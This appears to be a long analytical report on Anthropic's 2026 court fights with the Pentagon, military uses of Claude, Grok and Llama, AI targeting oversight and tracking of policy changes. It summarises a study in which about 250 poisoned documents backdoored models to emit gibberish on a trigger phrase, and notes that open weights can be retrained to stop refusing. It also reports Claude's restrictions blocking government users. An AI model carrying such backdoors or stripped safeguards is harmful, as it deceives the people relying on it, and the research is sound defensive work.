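To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that protected speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. Lin found the evidence in the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced the penalties. In his memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

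The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin was not persuaded, because the two bans had been in force for two years before anyone suggested they were a security risk, and officials did so only after the disagreement had become public. She also relied on the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. She took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company. That inference seems too strong, since Hegseth had offered on 24 February to spare Anthropic if it accepted those terms.

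Lin's reading of section 3252 does not depend on anyone's motives. Under that law, a supply chain risk exists when an "adversary" might tamper with a national security system to spy on it or stop it working properly. Lin held that Congress meant covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component, which are quite different from a company openly insisting on a contract term.

The technical case against Anthropic also weakened during the lawsuit. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Its lawyers then argued that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government also conceded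 that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

Officials had also skipped several required steps. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it instead. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the penalties took effect, and Lin held that this separately violated its right to due process.

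Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers and to end contracts lawfully, and she did not order it to keep buying Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling protects a company's right to criticise the government and still compete for its business, but it does not give developers a right to sell to the military on their own terms.

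Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, argued against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander might well hesitate to rely on a product whose maker has ruled out some uses. But Anthropic's control was only contractual, and the military could have avoided the uncertainty by not renewing the contract.

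### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second case concerned the 2018 Act. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under that law can take its case straight to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Michael called this case "more important" than the one in California, and accused Anthropic of shopping for a favourable court by suing there. But Anthropic had to sue in two places because the government had used two laws.

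On 8 April, during the war with Iran, the Washington judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered it. In their order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI in wartime. So from April, Lin's injunction protected Anthropic from three of the four measures, but the fourth stayed in force.

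*Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reconsidered the exclusion and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic challenged that decision too, and the court combined the two petitions. On 25 September the court rejected both by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and was joined by Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees.

Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk of the kind the 2018 Act covers. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the facts Katsas relied on. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to stop it doing certain tasks, and these had more than once blocked requests from government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation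 under way overseas. For Katsas, these facts raised the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

He said that the president and the defence secretary must weigh this danger, which he did not call inevitable, against the danger of using AI with too few limits. He found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

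Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she disagreed over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought did not fit Anthropic. If she is right, the Pentagon had no power to use the Act against the company, and a court would not need to decide how dangerous a refusal by Claude might be.

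### Why the courts disagreed

The different wording of the two laws is part of the explanation. Section 3252 requires an adversary, whereas the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. An American supplier that refuses to comply fits the second definition more easily, although the words around "any person" still suggest deliberate interference more than an honest refusal.

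The judges also reviewed different government actions. Lin assessed a president's order to every agency and a ban on private business that the government's own lawyers admitted no law authorised. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems. That is a much more reasonable aim for a military, and the angry posts of 27 February had less bearing on it.

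The judges' most important disagreement was over what Claude's refusals prove. Lin saw the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a problem with the wrong version of the product, which Anthropic had fixed. Katsas saw the refusals as evidence that a model might fail troops. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, he said at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

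Both remarks are true of every large language model, and the Pentagon did not designate OpenAI a supply chain risk even though OpenAI claims full discretion over filters that can block a request. Anthropic differed because it had rejected the Pentagon's terms and said so in public. Lin thought the penalties were for speaking out, while Katsas thought the Pentagon was responding to the rejected terms.

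The evidence partly supports each explanation. Hegseth had demanded the contract term before Amodei published his refusal, so the term mattered to him. But an official who only wanted a more dependable supplier would have had no reason to forbid a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. Katsas's explanation fits the exclusion from military systems fairly well but doesn't fit Hegseth's wider ban, which was not before Katsas's court.

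The courts' findings on notice are easier to reconcile because they concern different points in time. Lin found that Anthropic could not respond before the penalties began. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the company had been able to object and the Pentagon had reconsidered.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's wider warning that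 American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on 20 November that this one probably would, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. In early December there was no public sign of a decision, so the exclusion remained in force. The government's appeal against Lin's first injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A higher court may have to choose between the two accounts of why Hegseth acted.

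### What refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company about the dispute. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

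Reuters reported in September that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. The estimate it gave Lin was a forecast that assumed she would not intervene, and she had suspended most of the measures within a month. The actual loss may therefore be much smaller, and the company has an interest in making it sound large.

In January, the military could not do without Anthropic as a supplier. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI workload away from the company and expected to finish by the end of the month. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, adds that Palantir's Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael did not say whether the replacements worked as well as Claude.

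Meanwhile, Anthropic grew rapidly. Early in 2026 it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and by March more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. By late August it was preparing to go public, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

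The government cited this revenue growth as evidence that the label had not damaged Anthropic's reputation. Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the penalties. For the same reason, the growth does not prove that refusal does a developer little financial harm. Customers and investors were dealing with a company that could still sell to contractors and civilian agencies, and they might have behaved very differently if Hegseth's ban on doing business with it had stood. Some people may have chosen Claude because Anthropic refused, but there is no way to tell how many.

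Some parts of the government still dealt with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it first offered for defensive cybersecurity, and within weeks Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether the agency accepted Anthropic's two bans. But a department that really feared sabotage by the company would be unlikely to want its newest model, and Lin treated the discussions as further evidence that the stated fear was not genuine.

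### A safety commitment loosened in the same month

While Anthropic was defending its limits on military use, it weakened a different kind of promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework dating from 2023. The company had broadly committed not to train or release more capable models until it had safeguards to match their dangers, even if that meant stopping while others went ahead.

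The February 2026 revision removed what the Center for AI Safety described as a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. The new version relies more on voluntary restraint and less on firm rules. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it alone kept strict commitments, it would fall behind competitors that did not, and the world would be little safer.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger safeguards, replied that this reasoning is self-reinforcing, because each company that loosens its commitments speeds up development and gives the others a reason to loosen theirs. It also pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had a robust commitment of this kind. This supports Anthropic's claim that it would have been holding back alone, but it also shows that competitors have few such commitments left to copy.

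No public evidence connects the revision to Hegseth's ultimatum, though both came in the same month. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change its usage terms, but the framework does not regulate what customers do with a model once it is on sale, so loosening it gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. The newsletter reported both events in one issue without suggesting that one had caused the other. Anthropic may have been less willing to accept another handicap while under attack from its government, but that is speculation.

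The two decisions are still comparable because Anthropic faced much the same argument in both. Altman defended signing with the Pentagon by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise take the work. Anthropic rejected that argument for military contracts but accepted a version of it for catastrophic risks. One reasonable defence is that a developer that refuses one customer loses some revenue, whereas one that pauses its best models could lose its place among the leading laboratories. If that was Anthropic's reasoning, it decided which limit to keep by how much each threatened its position.

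### What the two bans still restrict

Anthropic has not withdrawn either ban or softened the wording. After the designation, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

It is harder to say whether the military respected the bans while it had Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, cites several accounts that Claude, built into Maven, was the main AI tool of the US command running the strikes on Iran in March. It helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, all of which are decision support that Anthropic's limits permit. No public evidence shows that anyone used Claude for either banned purpose, but Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it would probably not have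 known if someone had.

Anthropic's bans no longer affect the classified work that the Pentagon has moved to other companies. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons restricts the military less than Anthropic's did, and Google probably cannot enforce its own. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of uses it objected to, but it did not stop the military from looking to other companies for those uses. The refusal may have influenced the Pentagon's conduct mainly by helping OpenAI obtain stronger wording on surveillance.

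As the law stood in early December, a developer that rejects a term the Pentagon considers essential can lose all its military business, including work it does through contractors. Lin's ruling bars the government from also ruining the company's other business in retaliation for complaining in public. Anthropic could withstand that result because most of its customers are civilians and it could pay for two lawsuits at once. A small firm that sells drone software mainly to the Pentagon would have neither advantage, and a threat like the one Hegseth made on 24 February would probably make it sign.

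## Whether supplying models for weapons conflicts with safety commitments

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts because it would not give up two limits, yet the military reportedly used Claude to help plan air strikes within hours of the break. Critics often accuse AI developers of hypocrisy over weapons-related licensing, which means letting a government or arms maker use a model in developing, targeting or operating weapons, directly or through an intermediary. Their accusation can be set out as an argument:

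1. The company made a commitment.
2. The company's licence permits a certain use.
3. The commitment rules out that use.
4. So the company breaks its commitment by granting the licence.

The conclusion also requires that the commitment was still in force when the company granted the licence, and that it covers what the company lets others do as well as what it does itself.

### How companies answer the charge

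Safety frameworks cover catastrophic risks and do not limit ordinary military use. A developer can therefore say that it made no commitment against such use, unless another of its documents has a rule about weapons or about harming people.

A company can also reply that it had already withdrawn the commitment. Google removed its ban on weapons 14 months before signing its classified agreement with the Pentagon. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026), a post on OpenAI's changing rules for military work, describes such guardrails as "evolving commitments subject to revision". If the dates are right, withdrawal answers the accusation that a company broke its word, but it does not show that the principle survived.

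Another defence is that the model only provides decision support. This is a good answer for a company that ruled out only autonomous weapons, but it is much weaker under a ban on all military use, or under Google's old ban on technology meant to "directly facilitate injury".

Finally, a supplier can argue that the army, not the company, carries out the attack. A company that promised not to build weapons can use this defence more easily than one that signed the 2018 pledge not to "support" lethal autonomous weapons. The defence fails against a usage policy, because a usage policy exists to control what other people do with the model. If a developer thinks an army deserves more latitude than other customers, that is a reason to write an exception into the policy.

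### Grok and the strikes on Iran

The best-documented military use of a frontier model came to light in a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 over gas turbines in Mississippi that help power its data centres. On 15 June, the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), which asked the court to dismiss the case, and attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

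The lawyers' brief states that during the war with Iran, Grok, working through the Maven Smart System, allowed American forces to attack 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. Stanley's own words seem to give Grok a less direct role. Middle East Eye's *US used Musk's Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) reports that he credited "MSS workflows", meaning work done in Maven, and then praised the efficiency made possible by the government version of Grok. Maven contains much software besides a language model.

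The Pentagon has stated under oath that Grok runs inside Maven and sped up the strikes, but not that Grok chose or ranked any target. Stanley listed targeting among the missions the model supports, but Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, quotes a longer list of its functions that includes military planning, report writing, logistics forecasts and analysis of enemy positions. A model could speed up a bombing campaign considerably just by summarising reports. The headline of eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* therefore goes somewhat further than the evidence.

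Stanley also had a reason to make Grok sound important, because the government was arguing that national security would suffer if xAI's data centres lost power. He gave no dates for the 96 hours. According to L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026), Maven originally ran on Claude, and the government had to acknowledge in March that the military was still using Claude in the war. Both models may have contributed to the same strikes.

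On the first day of the war, American forces bombed a girls' school in southern Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them young children. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth on 12 March whether AI had identified the school as a target. Common Dreams points out that Stanley's statement did not identify any of the 2,000 targets. No public evidence connects either model to that strike.

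The charge of inconsistency mostly fails against xAI because the company never ruled out conventional weapons. Its usage policy bans "critically harming human life", but the ban would cover the strikes only if it applied to armies, and xAI evidently thinks it does not.

### Claude in the same war

Accounts of Claude's work on target identification rest mainly on press reports, such as the Wall Street Journal article cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Press reports are the only source for Claude's use in the January raid on Venezuela. The government has confirmed that the military used Claude in the war with Iran, but not which tasks Claude performed or whether officers followed its suggestions.

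If the reports are accurate and officers made the decisions, this use did not break either of Anthropic's two bans, and the company had relaxed its ordinary usage policy for the national security customers it supplied through Palantir.

A company can keep its promises and still act against its own reasons for making them. Amodei opposed fully autonomous weapons because current models are unreliable and a person must catch their mistakes. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should supply Claude for target identification only if the officers who check its work can catch mistakes in practice. In *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues doubt that officers can. They praise Anthropic for holding to its limits but think those limits allow too much, and argue that for now language models should probably be "nowhere near a targeting decision loop".

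### Human approval at speed

Jones, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), thought that striking 2,000 targets in 96 hours would have been almost impossible without AI. He may be right, but we cannot tell from the pace of the strikes how carefully anyone reviewed them. The pace was about one target every three minutes, so if one officer had approved them all, the checks would have been hasty at best. But 20 officers working in parallel around the clock would have had nearly an hour for each target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

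An American targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that with Maven he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. The Israeli magazine +972 reported the same year that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the magazine's sources, the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database and that analysts had to verify targets independently. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) write in *AI* that human oversight of such systems is often a "multi-second rubber stamp".

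At an error rate of 10 percent, an officer who reviews 100 names has to find ten mistakes. Checking the target's sex would catch hardly any of them, because most of the people wrongly marked would also be men.

People also defer to machines when they have no good reason to. In an experiment that Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, published in 2024, volunteers saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. After their first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The volunteers were not soldiers, and trained officers with more information might do better. But the experiment also left out the pressure of being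 under enemy fire.

Reliability also matters. In tests reported by Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven's algorithms did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Those algorithms were image-recognition systems, not language models, and they have probably improved since.

Dorsey and colleagues cite newer evidence, from 2025, on how easily someone could sabotage a language model. Anthropic and its research partners trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on data that included malicious documents. At every size tested, about 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. An officer would notice gibberish, but it would be harder to catch a model that had learned to mistake ambulances for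 troop carriers. The experiment did not test anything that subtle, and it used models much smaller than Grok or Claude.

None of this measures how often either model makes mistakes on real targets, and the Pentagon has not published a test that does. Defenders of military AI reasonably point out that tired people make terrible mistakes without software. The International Committee of the Red Cross nevertheless disputes that new technology makes war safer for civilians, and its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) states that such technologies often increase the risks.

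Comparing human and machine error rates may be the wrong test. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that errors in war usually come from a series of linked mistakes by people and machines, which are increasingly hard to separate. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces the habit of managing targeting through numbers back to the Vietnam War. When a guess about who is in a building appears as a score on a screen, an officer under pressure may well mistake it for a measurement.

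An officer's signature therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked the target. To judge whether Anthropic acted consistently with its argument, an outsider would need to know how long officers spent on Claude's suggestions, how often they rejected them, and what other information they had. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it probably did not know these things either.

### The drone swarm contest

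The Pentagon's drone swarm contest, announced in January 2026, raises the question of autonomous weapons more directly. DIU (2026), which ran it with the Navy and another Pentagon group, asked for software that turns a commander's intent into "machine execution". One official said this would directly affect the machines' "lethality". Another said the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. But a commander could understand this without having approved each target.

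The contest had five phases over six months. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the later phases included finding targets and eventually attacking them. These details come from the Pentagon's descriptions, but most of what is known about the competitors comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg.

Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and xAI had entered the contest together, and The Decoder adds that they were working on the whole project. Musk had previously argued against making "new tools for killing people" and had signed the 2018 pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. If the finished drone swarm could select and attack people by itself, helping to develop it would break the pledge even if only the user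 carried out attacks, because the pledge covers development as well as use. If an operator chose each target, the swarm would be semi-autonomous and the pledge would not apply.

OpenAI's reported role was only to translate commanders' speech, so it can say that it supplied an interface and did not direct any weapon. That defence fails if its software added details that an officer had left out of an order.

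Google and Anthropic acted in ways their published rules would not have predicted. Google had dropped its weapons ban a year earlier, so its published principles no longer barred it from competing. But Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that it withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, even though its proposal had been successful. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over its limits. Anthropic evidently thought that some kinds of swarm software were compatible with its ban on fully autonomous weapons, which fits Amodei's support for partial autonomy.

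### Llama and licensing through intermediaries

Meta made an explicit exception to one of the plainest rules against military use. Its policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, forbids "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, could use Llama. It extended the exception to close allies such as Britain and Australia, and in 2025 to others including France, Germany and Japan.

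Most of the usual defences do not work for Meta. The Llama rule applied to users and banned all military use, including decision support, and it was not limited to catastrophic risks. Meta can only say that it wrote the rule and was free to waive it. That is contractually correct, since a licensor can give a customer extra permission. But the new licences allow exactly what the original wording forbade, and Meta kept the ban for everyone else.

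On the day of Meta's announcement, the contractor Scale AI launched Defense Llama, a version of Llama adapted for tasks such as planning military operations. Scale had presumably been working on it for some time, so either Meta had already given permission privately or Scale had started without it. Because Scale deals with the military, Meta may never learn which operations Llama was used to plan.

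Llama's open weights make any limit on its use hard to enforce. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Meta cannot read that person's prompts or close their account, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Days before Meta announced the exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool from an early Llama model. Meta called this unauthorised but could do little about it. Meta can fairly argue that its ban kept Llama from American contractors, who respect licences, but not from their adversaries. This is a good reason to doubt the ban was worth having, although Meta knew when it wrote the ban that anyone could download the model.

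In May 2025 Meta and Anduril announced that they would develop headsets to give soldiers information about the battlefield and help them control drones. The Llama policy does not cover headsets, and Meta is not known to have promised to stay out of military hardware, so this work does not seem to break any published commitment.

### What humanitarian law asks of suppliers

International humanitarian law, which regulates how parties to an armed conflict fight, gives companies less guidance than their own principles do. According to *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a backgrounder from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, AI targeting has revived old debates about when companies lose the law's protection and when they can be held responsible for violations.

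The main rules on attacks require armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. SIPRI explains that these rules bind all parties to a conflict. A company that only sells software is not normally a party, so its customer has the duty to choose lawful targets.

The company's property can still become a target. The usual test is whether an object makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. In 2026 Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, although they also provided many civilian services. In the Mississippi case, Stanley argued that data centre capacity must be recognised "not merely as commercial infrastructure" but as a strategic tool. He was trying to protect xAI's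 power supply, but an enemy could use the same argument to justify attacking it.

Employees are civilians and lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer who fixes a general software fault from an office in California is very unlikely to be doing so, but one who adjusts a model for a particular attack might be. The SIPRI backgrounder predicts that this problem will grow, because many AI products need constant updates during use and some armies will rely on suppliers' help to understand what they have bought.

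States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether new weapons comply with the law. Dorsey and colleagues stress that a company's guardrails can add precaution but cannot replace these reviews. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn that the current enthusiasm for making military AI "lawful by design" could lead governments to leave too much of this work to industry. Pentagon officials would presumably agree that suppliers should not decide what is lawful, but they draw a different conclusion.

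A supplier's managers could in theory face prosecution for helping someone else commit war crimes. After the Second World War, a British military court convicted two managers of a firm that had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) examines this question for AI targeting systems under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The statute's ordinary rule on assistance requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A prosecutor would struggle to prove this against someone who sold a general-purpose model, even if the seller suspected how the buyer might use it. The court also tries only individuals, and the United States is not a member.

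In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) see a dangerous gap in accountability for decision support systems. They want courts to adapt the existing rules on commanders and accomplices instead of imposing strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) also published voluntary guidance for companies in January 2026, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, argues that states need such a framework because companies make important design choices long before an army deploys a system. That is true, but a company can ignore a voluntary framework as easily as it can rewrite its own principles.

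Humanitarian law does not require a company to keep its published promises, so a supplier could comply fully with the law and still break its own ban on military work. A supplier that kept all its promises could also provide a system that helped an army commit a war crime.

### Which cases are in conflict

The table judges each case by the commitment's original wording, including wording that the company later withdrew or waived.

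| Commitment | Supply or use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2014 ban on military use | Google's sale of Gemini to armed forces | Clear conflict, unless the founders had released Google from the ban |
| Llama's ban on military use | Meta's exception for US agencies and arms makers | Clear conflict |
| Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons | Claude's reported work in Maven | No conflict if officers chose the targets |
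| Musk's 2018 pledge | Grok's work in Maven | No conflict on the published evidence |
| xAI's ban on "critically harming human life" | Grok's work in Maven | Depends on whether the ban applies to lawful military force |
| Musk's 2018 pledge | SpaceX and xAI's entry in the drone contest | Depends on who selects the targets |
| OpenAI's red line on directing autonomous weapons | Translating orders for drone swarms | Depends on how much the model decides |
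| DeepMind's signature on the 2018 pledge | Google's classified agreement | Depends on whether "support" includes selling a general model |

Both clear conflicts involve promises to rule out all military use. Such promises are easy to test because any military use breaks them, regardless of who chose a target or how autonomous a drone was. xAI rates better than Meta in the table mainly because it promised so little, even though the Pentagon has linked Grok to 2,000 strikes.

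## How outsiders find out that a principle has changed

Outsiders can judge a company by its original wording only if they can find it. A company can replace a web page in seconds, and the new version seldom shows what the old one contained. Google announced its 2025 edit itself, so critics could respond at once. The American privacy group EPIC published *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) the next day. A year earlier, OpenAI had been less open about dropping its ban on military use.

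### OpenAI's edit of January 2024

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) quotes the key passages of OpenAI's usage policy before and after the edit:

| | Before 10 January 2024 | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Examples in the policy | "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | "develop or use weapons" |

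The old wording banned every military use, including paperwork. Under the new wording, which still banned weapons, an army could reasonably argue that using ChatGPT to draft purchase orders harmed nobody.

OpenAI described the change without mentioning armed forces. It wrote in its changelog, which is still part of its *Usage policies* (2026), that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". A spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

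In a later email, Felix gave a more specific reason. OpenAI wanted to take on some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed this. Both explanations may be true, but only the second explains why those particular words were removed, since OpenAI could have written a shorter, clearer policy that still ruled out military use.

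The Intercept reported the edit on Friday 12 January, two days after OpenAI made it. Palazzolo writes in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change had mostly gone unnoticed until then. The Intercept's reporters had a reason to watch the page, because the year before they had reported that OpenAI would not say whether it enforced the ban. A similar edit by a less prominent company might have gone unnoticed for months.

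Someone checking today could also miss the change by relying on an incomplete copy of the old policy. A third-party site reproduces OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) with the heading "Activity that has high risk of physical harm" but without the examples under it. A reader who compared only that copy with the 2024 version would not learn that OpenAI had ruled out military use.

OpenAI's notices have since become more informative. Its changelog entry of 21 October 2026, published a month before the new policy took effect, mentions approval requirements for national security uses. The policy now bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", but OpenAI may exempt specific partners case by case, and outsiders cannot see which partners have exemptions.

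### Archived copies and automated monitors

Outsiders usually catch such an edit by comparing archived copies. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a free public collection of old web pages, holds dated copies of many companies' policies, and ordinary text-comparison software marks every word that differs between two copies. The comparison shows exactly what a company removed and that the edit happened between the two dates. It doesn't show why the company made the edit or whether it had followed the old text.

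Outsiders can also easily miss a change if they watch only a developer's main policy. For example, Anthropic lists exceptions to its usage policy on a separate help page, and it updated that page on 16 March 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Automated monitors make the same comparison continuously. The commercial service behind ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks 59 AI platforms. In autumn 2026 it detected a restructuring of Anthropic's usage policy, effective 12 November, and the change of name to SpaceXSI in xAI's terms of service. It rated the restructuring "medium" and the name change "high", so a reader interested in weapons would do better to read the text than to rely on the ratings.

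ConductAtlas (2026) also recorded a change to OpenAI's usage policies on 23 May 2026 that OpenAI's own changelog doesn't list. OpenAI may have changed the substance without listing it, or it may only have fixed some formatting. Only paying subscribers can see the service's sentence-by-sentence comparison, but anyone can look for the difference in archived copies.

Researchers can also monitor a company's models instead of its published policy. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested OpenAI and DeepSeek models on more than 400 social issues and tracked what the models refused to discuss. They found their system could detect policy changes the companies had not announced.

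The same method could show whether a public chatbot had become more willing to help choose targets, but armed forces often get their own version, which this test would not cover. The Future of Life Institute notes, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Gov models "refuse less" when they handle classified material.

### Scorecards and indices

Several organisations publish scorecards, so readers don't have to compare documents themselves. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much developers disclose. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a site called Watchtower that tracks changes to safety policies and violations of them (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). AI Lab Watch, a site by Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what developers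 do to prevent catastrophes.

| Tracker | Most recent activity | Coverage of military use | Latest relevant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | July 2026; appears twice a year | One of 37 indicators | Grades for "Current Harms", which include military use: Anthropic B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, Meta D-, xAI and Mistral F |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Third edition, December 2025; appears yearly | Asks about government contracts and prohibited uses | Average score 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 |
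| Watchtower | Active in 2026 | None in the cases Gallagher describes | Problems with safety frameworks at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic |
| AI Lab Watch | Last updated 15 September 2025, as of July 2026 | Outside its subject | None on military use |

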